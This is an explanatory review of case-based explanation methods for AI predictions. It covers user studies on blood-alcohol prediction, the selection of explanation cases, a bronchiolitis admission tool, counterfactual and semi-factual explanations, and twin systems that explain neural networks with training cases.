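| Right predictions with a needless warning | 4 | 24 |

The low threshold makes the program overconfident, because most of its mistakes carry no warning. The high threshold flags most mistakes but also flags 24 good answers. Nugent and colleagues proposed a way to measure this trade-off so that developers could compare methods.

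Nugent and colleagues then tried the system on 12 people, again with the blood-alcohol problem. Users' confidence depended on the system being right, as the paper's title suggests, and warnings appeared to reduce it. They call the evaluation preliminary, and 12 people are too few to establish much. The effect of the warnings is also hard to isolate, because the system shows a warning and an opposing case only when it is unsure, and those predictions are the most likely to be wrong. Users may have lost confidence because of the warning or because the prediction itself looked doubtful.

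Even if warnings do reduce confidence, that isn't necessarily a fault. A driver ought to hesitate when the program predicts "under" with little certainty. The warnings are useful if they reduce confidence mainly in the wrong predictions.

### Four ways to show a case

The largest of the three experiments came twenty years after the first. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023), in *Cases are King*, recruited 110 people and analysed the results of the 89 who completed all 12 trials correctly. In each trial, a participant read about someone's time in a bar and entered the details into a program. The program predicted whether the person was over the limit and explained its answer in one of four ways:

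- The nearest neighbour alone.
- The nearest neighbour with a small table of how it resembled and differed from the new person.
- The nearest neighbour with the same kind of comparison in sentences.
- The nearest neighbour with a counterexample, so that the participant saw the most similar person over the limit and the most similar person under it.

For the driver, the first display would show case B, and the last would show case B beside case C.

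Everyone saw each display three times, in a random arrangement. This avoids the problem with the 2005 experiment, because the counterexample appeared with both easy and doubtful predictions.

Gates and colleagues also varied how people entered the details. One group of 26 filled in a form, while the other two groups answered questions one at a time, a method called conversational case-based reasoning. In the first question group, of 30 people, the program chose the order of its questions with a decision tree and stopped once it had a single best match. In the second, of 33, it asked first about the amount drunk and the last meal, which were individually the best predictors of the outcome, and then about gender, frame size and duration. The researchers expected the questions to make retrieval more transparent because users could watch the program narrow its search.

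After each trial, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision-making ("goodness"), whether it was convincing, and whether they would expect to trust the system's future decisions.

The type of explanation affected all three ratings:

| Rating | F | p | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness | 6.94 | < 0.001 | 0.071 |
| Convincingness | 5.02 | 0.002 | 0.055 |
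| Trust | 4.75 | 0.004 | 0.052 |

F is the ratio of the variation between the displays to the variation that chance would produce, and p is the probability of an F at least this large if the displays made no difference. The last column, η², is the share of the variation in ratings that the display accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1. Values between 0.05 and 0.07 mean that the display had a real but modest influence and that most of the variation came from elsewhere.

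The counterexample caused the difference. Gates and colleagues had expected it to help, because a case on each side of the limit gives the user some idea of where the boundary lies, but it scored lowest. The next table shows how many points higher each of the other displays scored on the five-point scale, after adjusting for whether the prediction was wrong and how similar the case was. Each figure is the midpoint of the 95% confidence interval that follows it.

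| Display | Goodness | Convincingness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour alone | 0.25 (0.02 to 0.47) | 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55) | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.49) |
| With comparison table | 0.38 (0.16 to 0.60) | 0.36 (0.11 to 0.61) | 0.30 (0.08 to 0.52) |
| With comparison in sentences | 0.37 (0.15 to 0.59) | 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.26 (0.03 to 0.48) |

These differences range from a quarter to two-fifths of a point. Depending on the group and the question, 46% to 60% of participants gave the comparison table a higher average rating than the counterexample, while 23% to 27% did the opposite. All four displays had favourable average ratings.

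Gates and colleagues describe the comparison table as helpful on all three measures, but its only significant advantage was over the counterexample. People rated the nearest neighbour about as highly without the table as with it, probably because anyone can compare two drinkers on five features at a glance. Gates and colleagues still expect comparisons to help in more complex domains. They cite an earlier study of a visual display for designing medicine tablets, but that study's evidence comes from two experts.

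### Does it matter how the program found the case?

None of the ratings differed significantly between people who answered questions one at a time and people who filled in the form, and the order of the questions made no significant difference either. Ratings also changed little from a participant's first encounter with a display to the third.

Gates and colleagues conclude that most of the explanation comes from the case itself. They find this encouraging for programs that pair case-based reasoning with a neural network, because it suggests that users may feel a decision is well explained even if they can't see how the program judged similarity.

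That is convenient for developers but less reassuring for users. If people are equally satisfied whether or not they can follow the retrieval, we can't tell from their satisfaction when a program has retrieved a case for a bad reason. The program in this experiment gave all five features equal weight, so frame size counted as much as the amount drunk, even though the researchers knew that the amount was one of the best predictors. None of the four displays was designed to explain the equal weighting.

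The absence of an effect is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Each participant used only one form of interaction, so the study compared groups of about 30 people and could have missed a small difference. Participants were also copying details from a description they had just read, rather than answering questions about their own evening, so they had little reason to wonder why the program asked for one detail before another.

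### Convincing people and informing them

All three experiments measured how people felt about an explanation. An explanation convinces people if it makes them more inclined to believe the answer. It informs them if it helps them to tell right answers from wrong ones. The two can come apart, as in this invented example, in which users see 10 right predictions and 10 wrong ones with each of two displays:

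| | Display X | Display Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that users accept | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions that users accept | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All predictions that users accept | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Users' correct decisions | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Display X is far more convincing, but its users make only 11 correct decisions because they believe nearly all of the program's predictions. Users of display Y reject a couple of good predictions and most of the bad ones, and make 15 correct decisions. An experimenter who measured only how convincing the displays were would recommend X.

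Researchers on this problem have often wanted their explanations to convince people. Cummins and Bridge say that theirs are meant to show why a classification is correct and to increase the user's confidence in the system. They asked 30 staff and students which of two past cases better supported a prediction, but they used only correct predictions, so the test did not measure whether a past case could persuade someone of a wrong one.

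Gates and colleagues chose the 12 trials so that the program would be wrong in about half of them, and did not tell participants which. Whether a prediction was wrong affected ratings of goodness (F = 18.8), convincingness (F = 20.0) and trust (F = 10.5). The similarity of the past case affected convincingness (F = 9.6) and trust (F = 8.2), but not goodness. The results suggest that people gave lower ratings to wrong predictions and to less similar cases, although Gates and colleagues say they can't be definite about the direction of these effects.

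If that reading is right, participants noticed a problem with the wrong predictions without any feedback. The past cases may have helped them, but they may also have relied on what they already knew, since people need little help from a program to judge that a small person who drank heavily on an empty stomach has a high blood-alcohol level. A group that saw predictions with no explanation would have helped to separate these possibilities, but every participant saw a past case in every trial.

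The trust ratings are harder to defend. Over the 12 trials, the program did about as well as a coin toss, but people leaned towards trusting its future decisions. This wasn't foolish, since they had no way to check its record, but it means people can give a favourable trust rating to a program that doesn't deserve trust.

The counterexample's low score is unsurprising, because a similar person with the opposite outcome is a reason to doubt the prediction. Some extra doubt is appropriate when half of the predictions are wrong. Whether the counterexample was a worse explanation depends on whether it lowered ratings more for wrong predictions than for right ones, as display Y does. Gates and colleagues report the overall effects of each display and of errors, but not how the two combined. They suggest that experts in a harder domain might make better use of a counterexample to find the boundary.

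The participants were also unusual. About 90% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly 70% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 37% said they could write AI code. Nearly all (97%) were concerned about how AI systems reach their conclusions. Gates and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for other people. People with technical training might compare two records more quickly than a typical driver, and be more comfortable with a bare table of features.

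### Rules and examples in a later test

People again responded well to past cases in the 2023 experiment, which supports the 2003 result about cases. But the experiment did not compare cases with rules. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Evaluating XAI*, on a different problem. Their participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and had to choose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, with advice from a fictitious system.

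A rule in this study gave the thresholds behind the advice, for instance that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. An example-based explanation described two past days, one at 7 degrees when a lower dose had proved correct and one at 31 degrees when a normal dose had been correct. A third group of participants got no explanation.

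The first experiment, with 45 people, measured understanding. After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and picked out the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were better at naming the decisive factor, while those who had seen examples did no better than those who had seen no explanation, who were already right almost 70% of the time. Neither kind of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the advice. People who had seen rules believed they understood the system better, but across the participants, how well people thought they understood it did not correlate with how well they did.

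The second experiment, with another 45 people, measured persuasion by how often participants followed the advice. The advice was right two-thirds of the time, and participants learned this from feedback during practice. In the test afterwards, both rules and examples made people follow the advice more often than no explanation did, whether or not the advice was correct. Examples seemed slightly more persuasive than rules, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). Neither kind of explanation significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

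This result is weaker than the clear win for cases in 2003, though it leans the same way on persuasion. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The explanations also differed. Van der Waa and colleagues always showed a pair of examples with opposite outcomes, similar to the display that Gates and colleagues' participants liked least, whereas the 2003 participants saw a single supporting case. The advantage of cases over rules may depend on leaving out the opposing case.

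Other experiments make it even harder to generalise from the pub results. Participants who judged the fairness of loan and insurance decisions tended to dislike case-based explanations. Warren and colleagues used the blood-alcohol problem to test what people had learned about a system. They found that counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the answer, improved people's predictions slightly more than causal explanations did.

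When van der Waa and colleagues talked to their participants afterwards, people valued the rules for being explicit and thought the examples inspired trust. Several found it hard to apply either to a new situation, and some wanted to know why a given factor should change the dose. Explaining that requires a causal model like the one CASEY used, because neither a threshold nor a pair of past days gives the reason.

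## The bronchiolitis system: choosing which past case to show

All the displays in the 2023 blood-alcohol experiment included the nearest neighbour, but a different past case may explain an answer better. Donal Doyle studied how to choose one and applied the results to bronchiolitis, a viral infection of young children. He built a case-based program to advise emergency doctors on whether to admit an infant with bronchiolitis or send the child home. According to his doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, Kern Medical Center in Bakersfield, California, used and evaluated the program during its bronchiolitis season.

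The program compares an infant with past patients on nine clinical features, including the response to treatment, and recommends admission or discharge. It supports the recommendation with an explanation case, a short text that gives points for and against, and a statement of its confidence. Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, reproduce a sample printout that recommends admission. It includes these features:

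| Feature | New patient | Explanation case | Healthier child, according to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.2 | 1.8 | Explanation case |
| Work of breathing after treatment | Same | Improved | Explanation case |
| Retractions (skin pulling in around the ribs) before treatment | None | Moderate | New patient |
| Oxygen saturation before treatment | 99 | 98 | New patient |
| Heart rate after treatment | 129 | 129 | New patient |

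The program's argument is that doctors admitted the child in the explanation case even though that child was older and responded better to treatment. The text then lists the features on which the new patient seems healthier, which weaken the argument, and ends with a statement of "reasonable confidence" in the prediction. One of the listed features is a lower heart rate, but the table gives 129 for both children. Either the difference disappeared in rounding or the text is wrong.

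Under Horty's *a fortiori* rule for legal precedents, the admission of the patient in the explanation case would force the same decision now if that patient had been at least as healthy as the new one in every respect. That patient was healthier in only some respects, so the doctor still has to judge whether a poor response to treatment matters more than easy breathing beforehand.

The outcome in this case base is also a doctor's decision, unlike a breathalyser reading, so an admission doesn't prove that the child needed to stay. Walsh and colleagues had found that Kern discharged more infants than a second emergency department did, and that more of its discharges failed. A program that learned from Kern's records could repeat the hospital's mistakes along with its good decisions.

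### When the nearest neighbour proves little

In the earlier example of the invented drinkers, when the program predicts that the driver is under the limit, the nearest neighbour, B, is weak evidence because B drank less than the driver. A is stronger evidence because A drank 7 units to the driver's 5, weighs less than the driver and was still under the limit.

Cummins and Bridge suggest that the opposite prediction, "over", is more convincing if the program shows a heavier person, or one who drank less, who was still over the limit. These are all marginal cases, because they lie between the query and the boundary between outcomes. In *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004), Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues proposed choosing the explanation case by a separate measure, which they called explanation utility.

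### Scoring explanations by hand

Their method works as follows:

1. The program predicts the query's outcome from its nearest neighbours in the usual way.
2. It rules out past cases with a different outcome.
3. It scores each remaining case on each feature, using curves that a domain expert has drawn for each outcome. If the prediction is "under", the curve for alcohol gives higher scores to people who drank more than the driver. If the prediction is "over", it favours people who drank less.
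4. It takes a weighted average of the scores and shows the user the case with the highest result.

The last step uses almost the same formula as the similarity measure:

utility(X, Q) = Σ w · score(X, Q, outcome) / Σ w

Each score now depends on the direction in which X differs from Q. Suppose an expert gives 1 to a value that equals the driver's, 0.9 to a small difference that makes the past case more marginal, and 0.3 to a small difference that makes it less marginal. A's utility is (0.9 + 0.9 + 1) / 3 = 0.93, and B's is (0.3 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.77, so the program shows A. A person identical to the driver would score 1 and rank above both, as an exact precedent should.

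The scores also fall when a past case is too different from the query. Someone who drank 14 units and was under the limit would be a more extreme precedent than A, but the driver might suspect a faulty breathalyser. How quickly the scores should fall depends on the domain. Cummins and Bridge report that experts on bronchiolitis wanted a sharper drop for a child's age than the one used for alcohol.

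Getting the curves right takes work. A program with m features and n outcomes needs up to m × n curves, so nine features and two outcomes, admission and discharge, need up to 18. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, report that Doyle's team had to redefine its measures halfway through a user test to better match users' judgements. They consider this a major drawback, because the method assumes that its designers already know which differences people will find convincing.

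The first test of the method was encouraging but very small. An expert preferred the marginal case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

### KLEOR: using the nearest unlike neighbour as a guide

Cummins and Bridge wanted to find marginal cases without any hand-drawn curves. Their KLEOR methods (short for "knowledge lite explanation oriented retrieval") need only the similarity measure that the program already has. The nearest unlike neighbour should be just over the boundary, so a past case between it and the query should be marginal. All three versions choose a case with the predicted outcome:

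- Sim-Miss chooses the case most similar to the nearest unlike neighbour.
- Global-Sim does the same, but considers only cases that are more similar to the query than the nearest unlike neighbour is. This rules out cases that are close to the boundary but in a different region from the query.
- Attr-Sim counts the features on which a past case is closer to the query than the nearest unlike neighbour is. It chooses the case with the highest count and uses similarity to the nearest unlike neighbour to break ties.

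The driver's nearest unlike neighbour is C, who drank 9 units, weighs 75 kg and was over the limit. A's similarity to C is 0.933 and B's is 0.8, so Sim-Miss chooses A. Both A and B are more similar to the driver than C is, so Global-Sim also chooses A.

Attr-Sim, however, chooses B. Everyone ate a full meal, and A and C weigh the same, so alcohol is the only feature on which A is closer to the driver than C is. B is closer than C on both alcohol and weight. The similarity formula ignores direction, so B's 4 units count as close to the driver's 5 even though they are on the opposite side from C's 9. For numeric features, the rule is therefore not equivalent to requiring a value between the query's and the nearest unlike neighbour's, although Cummins and Bridge write that it is. A version of Attr-Sim that checked the order of the values would choose A.

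The nearest unlike neighbour can also lead the search to the wrong case. When several neighbours vote on the prediction, one with the opposite outcome may be outvoted. That neighbour may be an exception on the query's own side of the boundary, in which case a past case between it and the query is not marginal. Cummins and Bridge therefore use an unlike neighbour only if it is farther from the query's nearest like neighbour than the query is.

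They compared the three versions with the hand-built measure on their pub records. Each of 30 staff and students saw six pairs of explanation cases and chose the more convincing case in each pair. Each method was in 90 comparisons, a few of which had no winner. The last column of the table comes from a separate computer test with 4,200 queries.

| Method | Comparisons won | Comparisons lost | Queries with no suitable case |
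|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built utility | 14 | 70 | 5% |
| Sim-Miss | 61 | 24 | 20% |
| Global-Sim | 36 | 47 | 41% |
| Attr-Sim | 57 | 27 | 24% |

In direct comparisons, Sim-Miss beat the hand-built measure 27 times to 2. Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that their curves for the hand-built measure may have been wrong, although better ones would have taken even more work. Sixteen of the participants had already heard the argument for marginal explanations, but the other 14 had similar preferences. The test did not include the nearest neighbour, so it shows which marginal cases people preferred but not whether they preferred marginal cases to the nearest neighbour.

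*Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation* uses another method, which Aryal and Keane describe in their survey. The program fits a simple statistical model to the cases around the query to estimate how likely each neighbour is to have the predicted outcome. It then shows the neighbour that the model places closest to the boundary.

Searching near the boundary risks selecting incorrect records, because errors in the data tend to look like marginal cases. If someone mistakenly recorded a heavy drinker as "under", that record would seem to be an ideal precedent for the driver. Cummins and Bridge consider KLEOR especially vulnerable, since it picks the most marginal case available. They also concede that their explanation cases are not the ones that produced the prediction, but don't regard this as a major loss of faithfulness. This mismatch is more serious when the prediction is wrong,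 because the search considers only cases that agree with the prediction and so can find a persuasive precedent for a mistake.

### Features that count against the answer

An explanation case often supports the prediction on some features and undermines it on others. Cummins and Bridge give the example of a person who weighed more and drank less than the query but was still over the limit. Those two differences support predicting "over" for the query, but the person had also eaten less, which undermines the prediction. A user who notices the smaller meal may dismiss the case.

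McSherry's 2004 work offers a remedy, which is to mark the features that count against a conclusion as well as those that support it. Cummins and Bridge add that a program should show why the opposing features don't matter. The bronchiolitis text mentions an opposing feature, the new patient's less severe retractions, but doesn't explain why the poor response to treatment should outweigh it. To explain that, the program would need medical knowledge like CASEY's.

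The problem grows with the number of features. Cummins and Bridge watched an expert struggle to judge explanation cases with 14 features, and they suggest hiding the less important features. But they warn that users who notice the omission may think the program is trying to deceive them.

### How doctors rated the explanations

Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, concluded that the explanations made the bronchiolitis program more useful to practitioners. Walsh and colleagues then examined whether doctors agreed about its output. The clinicians who had treated 109 infants rated the recommendation, the explanation case and the text for each child. They did not see the printout until their next shift, so it could not influence their decisions. Two specialists in children's emergency medicine, both of whom had published research on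 bronchiolitis, rated the same printouts from the patients' records.

Walsh and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The researchers had predicted values above 0.6.

| Raters | Agree with the recommendation? | Explanation case useful? | Text useful? |
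|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinicians and specialist 1 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Treating clinicians and specialist 2 | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Specialists 1 and 2 | 0.56 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

On the explanation case, the treating clinicians and specialist 2 agreed 84% of the time, counting near misses as partial agreement, but the same percentage would be expected by chance from their ratings. The two specialists agreed no better with each other.

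Low agreement means that one doctor's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to another's. This is a problem for hand-built utility measures, since curves that satisfy the expert who drew them may not suit other users. It also weakens the early result in favour of marginal cases, which came from a single expert. Low agreement doesn't mean that the explanations were bad, however. The treating clinicians consistently rated the program higher than the specialists did, and Walsh and colleagues suggest that specialists may find any such tool less useful because of their expertise.

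Some factors that affect the decision are not in the records. Walsh and colleagues mention how far away the family lives, how reliable the parents are and whether the hospital has a free bed. They also cite a study that linked dirty fingernails in mothers to dehydration in infants. Two children with identical records may therefore need different decisions, so no method of choosing between records can explain the difference.

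### The nearest unlike neighbour as a counterfactual

KLEOR uses the nearest unlike neighbour only to find another case. A program can also show it to the user as a counterfactual explanation. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, illustrate this with a man whom a program predicts to be over the limit:

| | Query | Good counterfactual | Bad counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
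| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Drinking time | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Gender | Male | Male | Female |
| Stomach | Empty | Empty | Full |
| Units | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Outcome | Over | Under | Under |

The good counterfactual differs from the man's case only in drinking time, while the bad one differs in four ways, so he can't tell which of them matters. Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual good if it differs from the query on at most two features. They base the limit on evidence that people learn unfamiliar categories more easily when only one feature changes at a time.

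They also suggest that the man could act on the good counterfactual by not drinking for 30 minutes. That doesn't follow, because a difference between two people doesn't necessarily show what would happen if one of them changed. The other person spread the same six units over a longer period, whereas this man has already drunk his. As Nugent and Cunningham pointed out, his blood-alcohol level may keep rising for a while after his last drink.

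Keane and Smyth looked for good counterfactuals in 20 datasets often used to test case-based programs. They compared pairs of cases with different outcomes and counted the features on which each pair differed. The proportion of good pairs was 1.5% in a blood-alcohol dataset and no more than 0.3% in any other.

These percentages make the shortage look worse than it would be for a user. The blood-alcohol dataset has 9,291 cases and 19 million pairs, so 1.5% is about 285,000 pairs, or an average of roughly 60 per case. The proportion of cases with at least one good counterfactual is more informative. Keane and Smyth found it was only about 11% across five datasets, even when they treated values within 1–2% of each other as equal.

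### Building new counterfactuals from past pairs

If the case base has no good counterfactual, a program can create one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed searching for an artificial case x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the query, x′ is the artificial case, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the output the user would like, and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises a case that does not produce the desired output, the second penalises one that is too far from the query, and λ sets the balance. Keane and Smyth object that such searches can create implausible cases because the searches don't refer to any real ones.

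Their own method borrows from pairs of past cases that are already good counterfactuals for each other. Suppose the case base contains the man in the table and his good counterfactual. The new query is a man who weighs 85 kg and drank 7 units in one hour on an empty stomach. The model predicts "over", and no past case is a good counterfactual for him. The program then does the following:

1. It retrieves the pair whose "over" member is most similar to the new man, which is the pair from the table.
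2. It builds an artificial case. The pair match on weight, gender, stomach and units, so it copies those values from the new man. They differ on drinking time, so it takes the 1.5 hours from the counterfactual.
3. It asks the model to classify the artificial case. If the answer is "under", the program has a good counterfactual.
4. If the answer is still "over", it tries the drinking times of other people who were under the limit, starting with those most similar to the new man, until the answer changes or it runs out of people.

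These are the retrieve, reuse and revise steps of Aamodt and Plaza's cycle, applied to pairs. In the five datasets, reuse alone raised the average share of queries with a good counterfactual from 11% to just over 40%, and revision raised it to just under 94%. After reuse, the artificial counterfactuals were about 20% farther from the query than natural ones, and after revision they were about 10% farther.

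An artificial counterfactual offers much less justification for a prediction than a past case does. The program made up the 85 kg man who drank 7 units in an hour and a half, so his "under" is the model's prediction, not a breathalyser reading from a real person. If the model is wrong about the effect of drinking time, the counterfactual will contain the same error. It is still useful for transparency, because it accurately shows how the model behaves near the query.

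### What people learn from counterfactuals

Researchers have proposed more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals but have tested only about a fifth of them on users. Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne ran a more demanding test than most, summarised in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand* (Warren, Smyth and Keane, 2022). In the first phase, participants predicted whether 40 drinkers were over the limit. After each answer, they saw the program's prediction, and some of them also saw a counterfactual or causal explanation. In the second phase, they judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations.

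People who had seen counterfactual explanations were more accurate than those who had seen none, but no more accurate than those who had seen causal explanations. In the 2023 experiment, people rated the display with a counterexample lowest. These results are compatible, because Warren, Keane and Byrne measured what people had learned, while the 2023 experiment measured how good an explanation seemed. People may learn from an opposing case even if they find it less satisfying.

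From the first phase to the second, people became more accurate on cases that depended on gender or a full stomach, but not on those that depended on weight, units or drinking time. Warren and colleagues attribute almost all the improvement to features whose values are categories.

They therefore consider a counterfactual better if it changes a category. In their example, a woman is over the limit, and an otherwise identical man is under it. She may learn from this how the program treats gender, but she can't act on it. A counterfactual that changed the number of units she drank would be harder to learn from but more useful the next time she drinks.

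Such counterfactuals are rare in most datasets, so Warren and colleagues convert numbers into categories. One version labels each value as high or low relative to the dataset's median. If the median weight is 94 kg, 90 kg is low, but 100 kg and 115 kg are both high, so the difference between those two is lost. The other version avoids this by labelling each value as higher or lower than the query's.

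The second version found counterfactuals almost exactly as close to the query as natural ones, but Warren and colleagues did not test the labels on people. The experiment showed an advantage for features that were already categories. Replacing "100 kg" with "higher" may not produce the same benefit, and it hides how large the difference is.

### "Even if" explanations

Recent work has returned to marginal cases, now calling them semi-factuals, which show what would not have changed the answer. Case A, for example, shows the driver that even after drinking 7 units, they would still be under the limit. The method of Doyle and colleagues and KLEOR both predate the use of this name in AI, but Aryal and Keane treat them as early ways of finding semi-factuals.

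Psychologists have found that counterfactuals and semi-factuals have opposite effects on how people judge causes. McCloy and Byrne told participants about Philip, who had an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. A counterfactual ("if only Philip had not chosen the sundae") made them more likely to see his choice of dessert as a cause. A semi-factual, in which he would also have reacted to a banana split, made them less likely to see it as one.

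A shows that the prediction of "under" is well supported, but it could endanger the driver by suggesting that two more drinks would be safe. The three recorded features even support that conclusion, because the driver weighs more than A and ate the same kind of meal. But the records omit gender and drinking time, either of which could put the driver over the limit.

In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) try to make semi-factual explanations more complete. In their example, a bank approves a $20,000 loan for Mark, who has a credit score of 550. The semi-factual explanation is that he could have borrowed $65,000. This leaves out that the amount depends on his credit score, so a friend with a score of 300 might draw the wrong conclusion.

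The method simulates raising the loan from $20,000 to $65,000 in small steps. At each step, it estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's decision to approve. As the loan grows, the loan amount contributes less and the credit score contributes more, even though the score stays at 550, because it has to offset a larger loan. The program finds the feature whose contribution rises most and adds it to the explanation.

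Aryal and Keane collected about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals from eight existing methods, including KLEOR, and found this pattern in 89% of them. In their user tests, people preferred the longer explanations. A similar explanation for the driver might add that 7 units would still be under the limit because of the full meal, which would warn anyone with an empty stomach not to rely on it.

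## Twin systems: explaining a neural network with its training cases

Many of the most accurate models do not reason from cases. A neural network passes a query's features through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Once trained, the network predicts without looking up past cases. But its developers usually still have the training data, and a second program can search that data for a case that supports the network's answer.

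Nugent and Cunningham proposed such a program in 2005. Most earlier attempts to explain a black box approximated it with rules or a decision tree, which meant losing either accuracy or readability. Nugent and Cunningham cite Pedro Domingos's finding that one approximation kept only 60% of the improvement from combining several models. Showing a training case avoids this trade-off, but the program has to find one that resembles the query in the respects that affect the black box's output.

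### Asking the black box what matters

Suppose that a network predicts breathalyser readings from only two features, units of alcohol and body weight. It predicts a reading of 20 for the driver, who has drunk 5 units and weighs 80 kg. The figures in this example are invented, but the steps are Nugent and Cunningham's:

1. The program creates artificial drinkers by changing one of the driver's features at a time, and asks the network for a prediction for each. A person who drank 6 units gets 26, and one who drank 4 gets 14. A person who weighs 90 kg gets 18, and one who weighs 70 kg gets 22.
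2. It fits a linear model to these predictions. The reading rises by 6 for each extra unit and falls by 0.2 for each extra kilogram.
3. It uses the sizes of these coefficients as feature weights. Over the ranges from the earlier example (10 units and 50 kg), they amount to 60 and 10, so alcohol gets six times the weight of body weight.
4. It searches the real training cases for the nearest neighbour under those weights.

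| | Units | Weight | Reading | Similarity with equal weights | Similarity with weights of 6 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5 | 80 kg | 20 (predicted) | | |
| Case D | 7 | 80 kg | 31 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Case E | 5 | 65 kg | 23 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

D is the nearest neighbour with equal weights, but E is nearest with the weights from the network, because the network responds strongly to alcohol and E drank the same amount as the driver. E's reading is also closer to the prediction, so E gives the driver a better reason to believe the prediction.

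The linear model only has to be accurate near the query. A straight line through the whole rise and fall of a person's blood-alcohol level would describe neither part well. The program therefore gives more influence to artificial cases that are closer to the query, and it calculates new weights for every query. For a man who had drunk nothing, the program calculated that the amount of alcohol was the only feature that mattered, which makes sense because body weight can't change a reading of zero.

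The program adds a short text about how the two people differ. In one example, the network predicted a reading of 26 for a 79 kg man who had drunk 9.9 units. The explanation case was a 70 kg man who had drunk 9.6 units over a longer period and had a reading of 21. The text attributed his lower reading to the longer period and the smaller amount, and left out the 9 kg weight difference because it had little effect in the linear model. In another example, where both men had drunk 4.9 units, the text mentioned their weight difference even though it was only 5 kg.

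Nugent and Cunningham consider both explanations convincing, but together they look odd. A heavier body dilutes alcohol more, so weight should matter more for a man who has drunk twice as much. The network may have learned the effect of weight badly, or the linear model may misrepresent the network. A user who noticed the discrepancy could not tell which.

*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) points out that Nugent and Cunningham did not test how useful their similarity measure was. It compared several measures by simulating analysts who judge an alert by what happened in similar past transactions. On two of its four datasets, including real fraud data from a Dutch bank, the simulated analysts needed about 20 past cases to do better than the model's own confidence score, so one case may be too little evidence for deciding whether to believe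 an alert. The most useful measure often compared each feature's contribution to the model's predictions instead of the features themselves.

### Matching contributions instead of features

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) uses contributions in the same way to explain neural networks. In a twin system, a network is paired with a nearest-neighbour program that uses the same training cases. The network makes the predictions, and the nearest-neighbour program finds cases to explain them. It measures similarity using information from the network. If the network predicts the price of a house, for example, the nearest-neighbour program can show similar houses that sold for about as much.

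A linear model shows what a contribution is. Its output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

f(x) = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ + b

In a linear model, the contribution of feature i is xᵢwᵢ, the amount it adds to the output. A neural network has no single weight for each feature, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Kenny and Keane therefore estimate the contributions with existing techniques such as DeepLIFT, which works backwards from the network's output through the layers, dividing the output among the features.

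Their method, COLE (short for "contributions oriented local explanations"), has three steps:

1. For each training case, it estimates how much each feature contributed to the class that the network predicts for that case.
2. It does the same for the query.
3. It retrieves the training cases whose contributions are most similar to the query's.

Nugent and Cunningham's method calculates weights for the query and applies them to every training case. COLE also takes into account how the network treats each training case. Suppose a large garden adds £40,000 to a network's valuation of a country house but only £5,000 to its valuation of a house beside a motorway. COLE would count the two gardens as very different even if they were the same size.

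Individual pixels make poor features because moving a digit slightly to the left changes most of them. An image network first converts the pixels into more abstract features, and COLE compares the contributions of those features. The user sees only the retrieved images, because the abstract features have no names.

The method is practical to run. Kenny and Keane needed less than two hours on a laptop to calculate the contributions for 60,000 images, and then less than half a minute for each new query. DEEL-AI has since added a version of COLE to its Xplique software. This version works with more kinds of network and more ways of estimating contributions.

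### How often the twins agree

To compare ways of weighting features, Kenny and Keane let the nearest-neighbour program make predictions of its own and counted how often they matched the network's:

agreement = number of test queries on which the twins give the same answer / number of test queries

A score of 1 means that the twins always agree. Kenny and Keane chose datasets on which an unweighted nearest-neighbour program was less accurate than the network, so that good weights could make the program more accurate. They also removed the training cases that the network misclassified.

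The table gives the average agreement on seven datasets, which cover subjects such as breast cancer, credit and the board game Connect Four. (It leaves out a method that worked on only four of them.)

| How the nearest-neighbour program judged similarity | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| All features equal | 0.911 |
| Nugent and Cunningham's method | 0.933 |
| One set of weights, from setting each feature to zero | 0.944 |
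| One set of weights, from changing each feature by 20% | 0.949 |
| COLE with layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.979 |
| COLE with integrated gradients | 0.987 |
| COLE with DeepLIFT | 0.990 |

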